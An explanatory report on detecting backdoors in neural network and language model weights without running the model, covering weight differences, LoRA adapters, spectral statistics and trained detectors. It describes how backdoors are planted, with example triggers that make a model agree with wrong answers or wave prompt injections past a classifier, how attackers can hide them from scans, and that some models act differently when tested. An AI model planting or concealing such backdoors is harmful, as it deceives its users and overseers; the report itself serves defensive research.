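# Scanning model weights for hidden behaviour without running the model

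## What is a weight scan, and what does it compare?

A weight scan examines the numbers in a neural network's file for signs that somebody has altered the network or trained it to behave in a way its user does not know about. A static scan does this without running the network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme named TrojAI, similarly defines "weight analysis" as searching a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without inference, that is, without running the model on any input.

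### Weights, fine-tunes and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these lists by large tables of numbers called matrices. The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the model's outputs match its examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. SmolLM2-360M, the small open model in the example below, has about 360 million weights, and there is no record of what each one means.

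Most people who train a model start by downloading an existing one, the base model, and fine-tune it by training it briefly on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, and an inspector who has both checkpoints can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones. If a weight is 0.4210 in the base model and 0.4213 in the fine-tuned model, the difference is 0.0003. Researchers write the whole table of these differences as ΔW. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) puts ΔW for an ordinary clean fine-tune at 0.06 to 0.11% of the size of the base weights, so the subtraction removes nearly everything the model learned about language in general and keeps the changes made by fine-tuning.

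Many fine-tuned models circulate as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters rather than full checkpoints. An adapter is a small add-on file that stores the weight difference ΔW as the product BA of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or 4 million entries, an adapter of rank 16 stores a B with 2,000 rows and 16 columns and an A with 16 rows and 2,000 columns. Together they contain 64,000 numbers, 1.6% of the original. The user downloads the adapter, merges it into the base model and runs the result. An inspector who has the adapter already has the weight difference and doesn't need to compute it by subtraction.

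### A model with a secret

Khilar gives an example of a backdoor in a model fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities, including questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima. To plant the backdoor, the trainer poisons one in eight training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the target answer to agree with the user's suggestion. The finished model still corrects the user unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

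The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on, here agreement with a wrong answer, is the payload. Together they make a backdoor, usually called a "Trojan" in the TrojAI literature. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload. Khilar measures it on 96 triggered prompts, and a working backdoor scores close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right. In these models it stays at about 0.88, as it would without the backdoor, so the owner has no reason to look further.

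A small number of poisoned training examples can install a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to detect prompt injection (text that tries to hijack an AI application) on 546 clean examples, plus poisoned ones that carried the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and the label "benign". In the first series of training runs, the trigger got 1 of 60 attacks past the classifier with ten poisoned examples, the same as with none. With 25, it got all 60 past. Clean accuracy was 0.957 for both the unpoisoned adapter and the one with 25 poisoned examples, so a buyer who compared them on the standard test would have seen no difference.

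Hidden behaviour does not need a trigger. Fine-tuning can also give a model a trait that affects all its answers but that its user has not noticed. Most of the research is on backdoors because they are easy to build on purpose and easy to score.

### Why scan without running

Testing a model for a backdoor is difficult, first, because the tester does not know what to type. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and SmolLM2's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 possible phrases of that length. Getting close to the trigger may not help. Lelle found that an adapter with the RFC backdoor responded to any reference to an RFC (a type of internet standards document), with 96% attack success on average, but that references of the same form to other bodies' standards worked only 17% of the time. A tester who tried a handful of official-looking citations but no RFCs would probably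 have passed the adapter.

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, listed 3,192,960 of them on its *Models* page in October 2026, and *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs" there. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) argue that methods which have to run each model on test inputs are too slow to check that many. They add that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make the results unreliable.

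People also cite the risk of running an untrusted model. That argument seems weaker than the others when the model only produces text on a sealed machine. It is stronger when software acts on the output, but even then a careful tester can limit the risk. For example, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) runs the suspect models and reconstructs the actions they request without carrying them out.

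A buyer usually has little besides the weights. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI focused on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data. They write that trigger inversion, rather than static scanning, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to an input that sets off the payload, which needs far more computation than static scanning.

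### Three searches under one name

"Model scanning" most often refers to a search for malicious code or concealed data, rather than for hidden behaviour. The search for malicious code is necessary because pickle, the default file format for weights in the PyTorch library, can execute code when a user merely loads the file. Hugging Face checks every upload for such code, according to its pages *Pickle Scanning* and *Malware Scanning*. Anyone who downloads a model can run a similar check with tools such as Picklescan and ModelScan, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes both. A search for concealed data looks for a message or a piece of malware that somebody has written into the last digits of the weights.

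This report covers the search for trained-in behaviour, which the other two kinds of search do not detect. The "Quartz ledger:" model contains no code and no smuggled file. All its numbers are ordinary weights used in ordinary arithmetic, so it would pass even a perfect malware scanner.

### What the inspector holds

A scan has to compare a weight with something else, because no weight is suspicious in itself. What the scan can find depends mostly on what the inspector has for comparison.

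A scan of a single checkpoint can only compare parts of the same model, such as one row of a matrix with the other rows, or one layer with its neighbours. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, for instance, counts a neuron's row as dormant if at least 80% of its weights fall below a size threshold, because an attacker might use such space. According to the paper, this describes the numbers in the checkpoint and does not establish that the neuron is functionally inactive.

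An inspector who also has the base can compute ΔW. A backdoor already in the base cancels out in the subtraction, so the base must be trustworthy. Subtracting the wrong base leaves a ΔW that mostly reflects how two base models differ. Finding the right base takes some work. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random from search results for two model families, and only 6 passed an audit for the intended base. The most common failure was targeting a different base model, which affected 66% of the adapters that would load. Some of these mismatches surely reflect loose search results rather than careless or dishonest uploaders, but an automated scan would encounter the same results.

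A clean population is a set of several fine-tunes of the same base that the inspector knows to be unaltered, and it shows which scores are normal. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's ΔW acted on it, did this for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, and found that the two rankings had a correlation of +0.78. Most of what the raw score picks up is therefore a property of the base. The inspector can correct for this by using the standard score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the clean average. Suppose the token "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, while clean fine-tunes average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standard score is 0.4, which is not unusual. If "ledger" scores only 3.0, but clean fine-tunes average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its standard score is 5. Standardising the scores therefore moves "ledger"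 above "the" in the ranking.

Finally, an inspector who has labelled examples of both clean and poisoned models can train a classifier to tell them apart. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat this as a common formulation of the whole problem, and the competitions they entered supplied the labelled models. Outside a competition, someone has to make the poisoned models. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues uses 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and it assumes that future attackers' adapters will resemble the 100 that the defenders poisoned themselves. Comparing a model only with clean ones requires no assumption about attackers, though it does assume that honest fine-tunes resemble each other.

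A scan does not always add these resources in that order. Some versions of the classifier that Huster and colleagues tested used labelled examples but not the base model.

### What runs, and what does not

In the strictest kind of scan, the inspector loads the weight matrices, multiplies and subtracts them, and computes statistics without running text through any model.

A looser kind of scan runs the trusted base model but not the suspect. Khilar's method needs this because the list of numbers that represents a token changes as it passes through the layers. Applying layer 12's ΔW to the list that stood for "ledger" at the start would therefore test the wrong input. Instead, the method runs every token through the base model, after five neutral sentence openings, and records what reaches each layer. This takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000, and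 the record can be reused for every later suspect with the same base. The method then multiplies the recorded values by the suspect's ΔW. The TrojAI report's definition, which allows no inference on any input, would strictly exclude this method. "Static scan" here covers both kinds because neither runs the suspect, which is the property a cautious buyer cares about.

Other methods start from the weights but also run the suspect model, so they are not static. *Watch the Weights*, an earlier work that Khilar discusses, takes the main directions of a weight difference and uses them to flag suspicious prompts as the model processes them. The distinction is also less clear once a static scan has finished. If the scan returns the word "ledger", the natural next step is to type likely completions into the model and see what happens.

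| Scan | What the inspector holds | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | suspect, base, a few clean fine-tunes | the base, once |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | adapter, labelled clean and poisoned adapters | nothing |
| Lelle's weight statistic | adapter, clean and poisoned adapters to set a threshold | nothing |
| Huster and colleagues | suspect, labelled clean and poisoned models, usually the base | nothing |
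| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | suspect, and the base where there is one | nothing at first, the suspect in a later phase |

### Singular values, with an example

Several of these scans use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part has an input direction (the kind of input it responds to), an output direction (what it then produces) and a strength. The strengths are called singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, and the directions are called singular vectors.

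Consider two tiny weight differences, with the rows separated by semicolons:

P = [6, 4; 4, 6]  and  Q = [6, 4; −4, 6]

The two matrices differ only in the sign of one entry, so any statistic that depends only on the entries' absolute values is the same for both. For example, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is √104, or about 10.2, for both matrices.

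P splits like this:

[6, 4; 4, 6] = [5, 5; 5, 5] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

The first part has strength 10 and the second has strength 2. P turns the input (1, 1) into (10, 10), which is ten times as long, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is only twice as long. Q turns (1, 1) into (10, 2) and (1, −1) into (2, −10), and both outputs are √52, or about 7.2, times as long as their inputs. Q's two singular values both equal √52, so it lengthens every input by the same factor.

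Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use two numbers to express this contrast. The first is the largest singular value's share of the total, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), which is 10/12, or 0.83, for P and 0.50 for Q. The second is the entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is each singular value's share of the total. Entropy is low when one part dominates and highest when all parts are equal; it is 0.45 for P and 0.69 for Q. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values per matrix, so the largest share can range from 1/16 (sixteen equal parts) to 1 (a single part), and the entropy from 2.77 down to 0. Computing these numbers takes little compute, because the thin factors B and A can be reduced to a 16 × 16 matrix with the same non-zero singular values as the full ΔW.

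The difference between P and Q might help reveal backdoors. A backdoor is a simple rule, such as "when you see this phrase, do that", and a simple rule might show up as one dominant part, as in P. Learning to write better code or follow varied instructions would spread over many parts, as in Q. This is only a hypothesis, and a harmless fine-tune can teach a simple rule too.

### Scoring a scan

The attack success rate describes a single backdoored model, over many inputs. To describe a scan one counts over many models.

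Suppose a scan gives four clean models suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three backdoored models scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the inspector flags everything above 0.4, the scan catches all three backdoored models but also flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. If the inspector raises the threshold to 0.65, the false positive rate drops to zero, but the scan misses the backdoored model that scored 0.5.

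The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Here the bad model scores higher in 11 of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The exception is the pair where the bad model scores 0.5 and the clean one 0.6. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1.0 means every bad model scored above every clean one.

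Both measures can make a scan look better than it is. Test sets are often small, and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models in the long run will still make no errors on a test of 50 clean models about one time in thirteen. A perfect AUC means only that some threshold would have separated the clean and poisoned models in that set, but an inspector has to choose a threshold before seeing the next model. Lelle's weight statistic had an AUC of 1.000 at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32, yet the threshold that worked for rank 16 adapters caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

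## Can a single checkpoint look suspicious on its own?

Comparing the parts of a single checkpoint with each other is enough to find most backdoors in one kind of image classifier, but the same test failed on language models of code.

### An inflated row in the final layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as types of traffic sign. The early layers of such a network turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The final layer is a matrix with one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies each row by the features, adds up the products to get a score for that class, and picks the class with the highest score. The backdoors in the study use a universal trigger, such as a small coloured patch, which makes the network assign any picture containing it to one target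 class.

Training on such a trigger should inflate the target class's row, because of the way training updates the final layer. After the network processes a picture with features z, row i changes by

η (yᵢ − pᵢ) z

Here η is a small step size, yᵢ is 1 for the picture's labelled class and 0 for the others, and pᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i. The bracket is positive for the labelled class and negative for the others. Each picture therefore adds a multiple of its features to the labelled class's row and subtracts multiples of them from the other rows.

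Most image classifiers pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No feature is then negative, so adding a multiple of the feature vector z can only raise a row's average weight, and subtracting one can only lower it. In clean training, only pictures of stop signs raise the stop-sign row. A poisoned picture has the target's label but keeps most of the features of the object it shows, because the patch covers little of the object. Pictures of every class therefore raise the target row, while only pictures of a row's own class raise any other row.

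Suppose the classes are stop, yield and speed limit, and the attacker targets speed limit. A stop sign with the patch has features (3, 0, 1), where the 3 comes from the sign and the 1 from the patch. The network gives "stop" a probability of 0.8 and the other two classes 0.1 each. The false label is "speed limit", so the brackets are −0.8 for stop, −0.1 for yield and +0.9 for speed limit. With η = 0.1, the speed-limit row changes by (0.27, 0, 0.09) and the stop row by (−0.24, 0, −0.08). The average weight rises by 0.12 in the speed-limit row and falls by about 0.11 in the stop row. A poisoned yield sign would raise the speed-limit row again and lower the yield row.

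As the network learns the trigger, the bracketed term approaches zero and the changes get smaller. The argument therefore gives the direction of the row's shift but not its size, and only experiments can show whether it is large enough to notice.

### Dixon's Q test

To find the inflated row, Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and apply Dixon's Q test, a method from 1950 for spotting one outlier in a small sample. They use the simplest version, which divides the gap between the two largest values by the range:

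Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose a ten-class network has row averages of 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.015, 0.016, 0.017, 0.019, 0.020, 0.022 and 0.060. The gap between the two largest averages is 0.038 and the range is 0.050, so Q = 0.038/0.050 = 0.76. If the largest average were 0.024 instead of 0.060, Q would be 0.002/0.014, or 0.14. When Q is high, the inspector can also identify the class the trigger leads to, because it has the largest average.

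The threshold comes from a printed table and depends on the number of classes. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. The threshold falls as the number of classes grows, so a Q of 0.76 with ten classes is well above it. An inspector can use the table without having seen another model, but it assumes that the row averages of a clean network follow a bell curve.

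### Results on image classifiers

The largest test used 502 clean and 174 backdoored models from TrojAI. The models covered seven architecture families, and the backdoored ones were trained with between 2% and 50% of their images poisoned. For solid-coloured polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to 0.492 cut the false positives to 1% but increased the misses to 8%.

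The other triggers were Instagram-style filters, which were harder to detect and change the whole of each picture in a different way. The paper's text gives a 2% miss rate for them with 9% false positives, but its table gives a 16.3% miss rate at the same false positive rate. The table is probably right, because the conference poster by Fields and colleagues gives 85% accuracy with 9% false positives. The thresholds behind all these rates came from the same models used to score the test, rather than from Dixon's table, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new models.

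On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, Q separated 20 clean models from 40 backdoored ones without error. The target row stood out whether the attacker chose the smallest class, with 210 pictures, or the largest, with 2,250. This is evidence against class size as the explanation. Poisoning adds pictures to the target class, and a class with many pictures might have an inflated row even in a clean network.

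Fields and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had poisoned with TrojanNN. This attack takes a trained network, finds internal neurons with a large influence on the output, designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains only part of the network. The target row was a clear outlier in two face-recognition models and two speech models, but not in a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph. In the age model, the target row had started unusually low and the attack had raised it only slightly. In the ten-class example, with 0.024 as the largest average, an attack that raised the lowest row from 0.010 to 0.018 would leave it in the middle of the group, with a Q of only 0.17. An inspector would need to compare the checkpoint with the original network to see such an increase.

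An attacker who knows about the test can avoid it by adding a penalty during training whenever the target row's average exceeds the overall average. This hid the outlier but lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. Fields and colleagues point out that the penalty creates a cluster of slightly negative weights in the target row, which is easy to see in a plot. But an inspector would have to know to look for it. Their poster describes a second method, in which the attacker trains a clean network, freezes its final layer, and then trains the backdoor into the earlier layers. This also hid the outlier, with some loss of accuracy and attack success.

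### The same test on language models of code

In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the inflated row in models that classify programs. One task was to decide whether a piece of code is safe or vulnerable, and the other was to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The triggers were a line of dead code, such as a check that always passes, or a renamed variable. In the first task, the trigger was meant to make the model call vulnerable code safe.

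Hussain and colleagues examined 27 poisoned versions of nine pretrained models, including CodeBERT and several sizes of CodeT5. Most of the backdoors worked. Those triggered by renamed variables succeeded on 93 to 99% of attempts. Those triggered by dead code succeeded on 97 to 100% in the comparison task, but on only 43 to 87% in the vulnerability task. For each model, they plotted the distribution of the final-layer weights for the two classes. A backdoor should have shifted the target class's curve to the right, but they found no such shift in any of the 27 models.

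They then froze everything except the final classifier and trained only that layer on the poisoned data, so any effect of the poison had to be in the layer they were inspecting. With renamed variables, the four such models they show had attack success rates above 60%, but there was still no major shift.

Hussain and colleagues suggest two reasons. The code models are much larger than the image models, so the backdoor may be spread over more weights. A line of dead code is also a subtler trigger than a coloured patch, so learning it may require smaller changes. The first reason does not explain the result for the frozen models, where the backdoor could not spread to the frozen weights.

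Other differences may matter more. The derivation requires features that are never negative, but transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, usually give their final layer features of both signs. A change to a row can then leave its average unchanged, as adding a multiple of (3, −3) does. The tasks also had only two classes, so a trigger that redirects every other class redirects just one. Dixon's Q cannot be used with two classes, because the gap between two values equals their range and Q is always 1. Finally, the poison made up only 2 to 5% of the training data. In the image models, Q tended to rise with the share of poisoned data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. The row test does not work on these code models, but it is unclear which difference is responsible.

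### Backdoors without a single target class

The row test also depends on the payload being one fixed class. An attacker could instead train a trigger that turns stop signs into yield signs, yield signs into speed limits, and speed limits into stop signs. Every row would then gain from one extra class, so the row averages would rise together and none would stand out.

A language model that writes text differs even more from the original setting. Its final layer has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and most payloads do not favour a particular token. The "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, for example, makes the model agree with whatever wrong capital the user suggests. One poisoned example raises the row for "Quito", the next raises the row for another city, and honest examples raise the same rows when those cities are the right answer. The model has learned a rule about when to agree, and most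 of that rule must be in the earlier layers, which combine the trigger with the user's suggestion. Many adapters also leave the final layer unchanged, so the merged model has exactly the same row averages as the base model.

A payload that always produces the same word is closer to the image case, because every poisoned example raises the average of the same row. But many clean examples also raise the rows for common words, and an inspector with a single checkpoint can't tell how much of a row's average came from clean examples and how much from poisoned ones.

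### Statistics of the whole network

If the backdoor could be in any layer, an inspector can summarise every layer and look for odd values. The simplest summaries ignore how the weights are arranged. They include the mean, the standard deviation, a histogram, and norms, which measure a matrix's overall size.

Other summaries depend on how the weights combine. One example is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW, the weight matrix W multiplied by its own transpose, which are the squares of W's singular values. In the earlier example, the eigenvalues are 100 and 4 for P, and 52 and 52 for Q. A layer of a real network has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, enough to draw a histogram.

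*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) studied the shape of this histogram in hundreds of public models. The eigenvalues of a matrix of independent random numbers fall within a limited range. In trained layers, the histogram often has a long tail of large values that roughly follows a power law, in which the density at eigenvalue λ is proportional to λ^(−α). Eigenvalues near 10 are 100 times rarer than eigenvalues near 1 if α is 2, and 10,000 times rarer if α is 4. A small α means a heavy tail, with relatively many strong directions, which Martin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the layer has learned a lot of structure from its data. Doubling every weight doubles the Frobenius norm but does not change α.

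Researchers developed these measures to judge how well a model was trained, rather than to find tampering. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) summarises the usual reading, in which an α between 2 and 4 indicates a well-trained layer, a lower value indicates over-fitting, and a higher value indicates an under-trained layer that is close to random. Across 19 ResNet image classifiers, a score that combined α with the largest eigenvalue of each layer accounted for 89% of the variation in test error, compared with 74% for the largest eigenvalue alone.

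The TrojAI programme applied similar statistics to backdoors. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which included Mahoney, extracted the simple summaries, several norms and the leading singular values from each layer. It also used the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. This is 1.04 for P, where one part dominates, and 2 for Q, where two parts are equal. Reese and colleagues report the results for seven rounds of the competition:

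| Round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 |

The statistics clearly contain information about backdoors, but the ICSI team used a classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned models to interpret them. The scores therefore do not show that a single checkpoint can look suspicious on its own. Detection also got worse as models grew, for the same dataset and trigger type. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this trend, because a larger model yields more statistics and the classifier needs more examples to learn from.

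### Why training quality moves the same numbers

Without labelled models, an inspector who finds an odd value in the weights has to decide whether it came from tampering or ordinary training. Training has a large effect on even the simplest weight statistics. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used such statistics to rank image classifiers by accuracy, with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

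Martin and colleagues compared OpenAI's original GPT with its successor, GPT2-small, which has the same architecture and number of layers but was trained on more and better data. Many layers of the original GPT have an unusually large α, and some have unusually small norms. An inspector looking for anomalies would flag the model, although Martin and colleagues attribute these values only to its training data. They also found that α varies with architecture, reaching about 8 in some layers of one family of image classifiers, and they advise caution when comparing models of very different designs.

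More recent work on language models has found other innocent causes of unusual weights. According to *AlphaDecay* (2025), two of the attention matrices in an ordinary Llama-2-13B model have consistently heavier tails than the feed-forward matrices in each layer, so it would be a mistake to flag a matrix merely for differing from its neighbours. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) compared two ways of setting the learning rate, the size of each training step, for a 135-million-parameter model. In one type of attention matrix, α was 1.68 with one method and 2.01 with the other.

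A healthy-looking α does not guarantee a good model either. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) tested a substitute for the layers that keep a network's internal values at a steady scale. In the largest models, trained on 118 million tokens of text, the substitute raised the share of layers with an α below 6 from 63.6% to 92.2%, but the loss, a measure of prediction error, was 27.9% higher on unseen text.

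Fine-tuning, however, hardly affects α. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed α for every layer in up to 499 language models. Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of it, had nearly identical eigenvalue histograms, both with an α of about 2.85, while Llama 2 was clearly different. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining, the long first stage of training, largely determines α. They use α to trace which base a model came from, which could help an inspector who needs the right base to subtract.

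This makes α less promising for finding backdoors. If all the further training that produced Tulu 3 barely changed α, a fine-tune with a few dozen poisoned examples would probably change it even less. A backdoor planted during pretraining might have a larger effect, but the inspector would have to distinguish it from the effects of the data, the learning rate and the architecture.

Interpretations of α also vary. Zhang and colleagues associate a larger α with over-trained layers and a smaller one with under-trained layers, the reverse of the usual reading. They estimate α differently, from a fixed half of the eigenvalues, which may partly explain the difference.

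### A language model that reads weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B to read another network's weight matrices row by row and answer questions about them, such as whether the network has dead neurons or whether one pathway dominates the attention layer. The system turns the answers to 13 such questions into a suspicion score and does not need the scanned network's base model.

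The training set consisted of about 4,400 tiny networks, none of them backdoored. Some were normal, and others had deliberate but harmless defects, such as added noise, amplified matrices or neurons set to zero. Kabra and colleagues describe one defect as the closest to a backdoor: a particular token, wherever it appeared, pushed the network towards a particular class.

On 50 clean networks and 50 backdoored with the standard attack, where the trigger is the first token of the input, the system averaged an AUC of 0.93 over five runs. A second test used a mixture of four attacks and compared the system with two simpler scores: the total norm of the weights, and a hand-made score based on the size of two attention matrices and how much one singular value dominates.

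| Attack | Total norm | Hand-made score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger is the first token | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, trained to keep the simpler statistics normal | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger is the last token | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| First token, with much weaker poisoning | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The total norm was close to useless. The hand-made score did best on the attack it suits, but no better than guessing when the trigger was the last token, because that backdoor largely bypasses the attention matrices. The language model was more consistent, with an AUC of 0.81 over the whole mixture. The test sets were small, so the narrower gaps in the table mean little.

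Even on the standard attack, the setting that caught 94% of the backdoored networks also flagged 20% of the clean ones. The tested networks each had one layer and about 2,000 weights, and every trigger was a single token that led to a single class. Kabra and colleagues expect the method to become too computationally demanding beyond a few million weights, far fewer than even a small language model such as SmolLM2 has. The system could also compare each network with what it had learned about normal weights from thousands of networks of the same design.

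## Can a detector learn from examples of clean and poisoned models?

A detector can learn to recognise poisoned models from labelled examples, and in several competition rounds such detectors separated clean from poisoned models almost perfectly. They need enough examples that resemble the models under test. The same detector may do no better than guessing on models unlike its examples.

The detector learns from models labelled clean or poisoned, as a spam filter learns from thousands of emails labelled spam or not. Each example is a whole network, represented by its weights or by statistics computed from them. Unlike the final-layer test, this approach doesn't require knowing in advance where a backdoor changes the weights. But somebody first has to train dozens or thousands of networks and poison about half of them.

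Examples are useful because no single statistic reliably separates clean models from poisoned ones. Huster and colleagues compared the average weight norms of clean and poisoned image classifiers from the TrojAI competition, since a poisoned model might need larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger. The averages overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time. A detector trained on the separate norms of every weight matrix was right 64% of the time on models it had not seen, so the pattern across matrices contains some information about poisoning that the average does not.

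### Reordered neurons

The main obstacle is that two files with different numbers can contain the same network. Consider a layer with two neurons, each of which multiplies the two inputs by its own weights and adds the results. Neuron 1 has weights 2 and 1, and neuron 2 has weights −1 and 3. The next layer multiplies the neurons' outputs by 4 and 5 and adds the results. For the input (1, 2), neuron 1 produces 2 + 2 = 4 and neuron 2 produces −1 + 6 = 5, so the final output is 4 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 41.

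Now swap the two neurons, together with the numbers by which the next layer multiplies them. The first neuron produces 5, the second produces 4, and the output is 5 × 5 + 4 × 4 = 41. The two versions agree on every other input too, because the swap only changes the order in which the network adds things up. But the list of weights in the file has changed from

(2, 1, −1, 3, 4, 5)  to  (−1, 3, 2, 1, 5, 4)

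and all six positions contain a different number. A detector that had learned to look for a high number in third place would treat these two copies of one network differently.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10^89 possible orders, and training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce any of them. Weights at the same position in the files of two separately trained models therefore usually have unrelated roles.

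The problem mostly doesn't affect models fine-tuned from a common base, because small changes leave each neuron in its place. The same is true of the weight differences in LoRA adapters. An attacker could still deliberately shuffle a fine-tuned model's neurons, which would spoil any comparison with the base. But the shuffled model would differ from its base far more than an ordinary fine-tune does, which an inspector should notice.

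### Sorting, histograms and networks that ignore order

The simplest remedy is to sort the numbers in each matrix. In the example, the first layer becomes (−1, 1, 2, 3) and the next layer becomes (4, 5) in both versions. Sorting keeps every value but loses track of which weights belong together. A different network, with neuron weights (2, −1) and (1, 3), has the same sorted list. For the input (1, 2), however, its neurons produce 0 and 7, and its output is 35 instead of 41.

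A histogram counts how many weights fall into each range of values. With ranges of −2 to 0, 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, the first layer of the example becomes (1, 1, 2). This is coarser than sorting, but the result has the same length for layers of any size, so one detector can handle models of different designs. A detector can also use histograms of singular values, which likewise stay the same when neurons change places.

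The third remedy is to build a detector that cannot respond to order. A team from SRI International, a research institute that took part in TrojAI, worked out which formulas have this property. A general formula for three inputs that allows products of two inputs at a time has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the single inputs and nine for the products. If the result must stay the same however one shuffles the inputs, most of the coefficients have to be equal, and only four free ones remain:

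y = a + b Σxᵢ + c Σxᵢ² + d (Σxᵢ)²

For a matrix, the equivalent formulas add up products of entries that share a row or a column, so they can keep some of the information that sorting loses. One such formula adds up each row, squares the sums and adds the squares. The example layer has row sums of 3 and 2, which gives 9 + 4 = 13 both before and after the swap. The other network, with rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), gives 1 + 16 = 17, so the formula can still distinguish the two networks. The SRI team stacked many such operations into a trainable network.

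These networks need a lot of memory. According to Reese and colleagues, the intermediate values for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit in 24 gigabytes. Those layers have only 10 million weights in total, compared with 360 million in SmolLM2-360M. Because of this memory use, the SRI team could use raw weights in only one round and used histograms in the others.

### An early result with 4,000 networks

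A meta-model is a network that takes another network's weights as its input. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) trained one on about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers. The classifiers were all convolutional networks, a standard design for images, trained to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes.

The meta-model detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers in the test models came from the same distribution as those in the training examples. For other kinds of trigger, the abstract reports only "some success", without a figure. The result showed that a detector can find backdoors from raw weights, though the conditions were favourable, with thousands of small networks that shared a single task.

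### A linear classifier on flattened weights

Huster and colleagues tried something much simpler. They wrote all of a model's weights as one long list and asked whether a weighted sum of the numbers could separate clean models from poisoned ones. The tool for this is logistic regression, which gives each weight Tₖ a coefficient cₖ and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + … + b))

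Suppose only two weights matter, with coefficients of 200 and −100, and b is zero. If those weights are 0.02 and 0.01 in a given model, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability that the model is poisoned. Training chooses the coefficients that best fit the labelled examples. Each architecture needs its own classifier, because the lists of weights must have the same length and layout.

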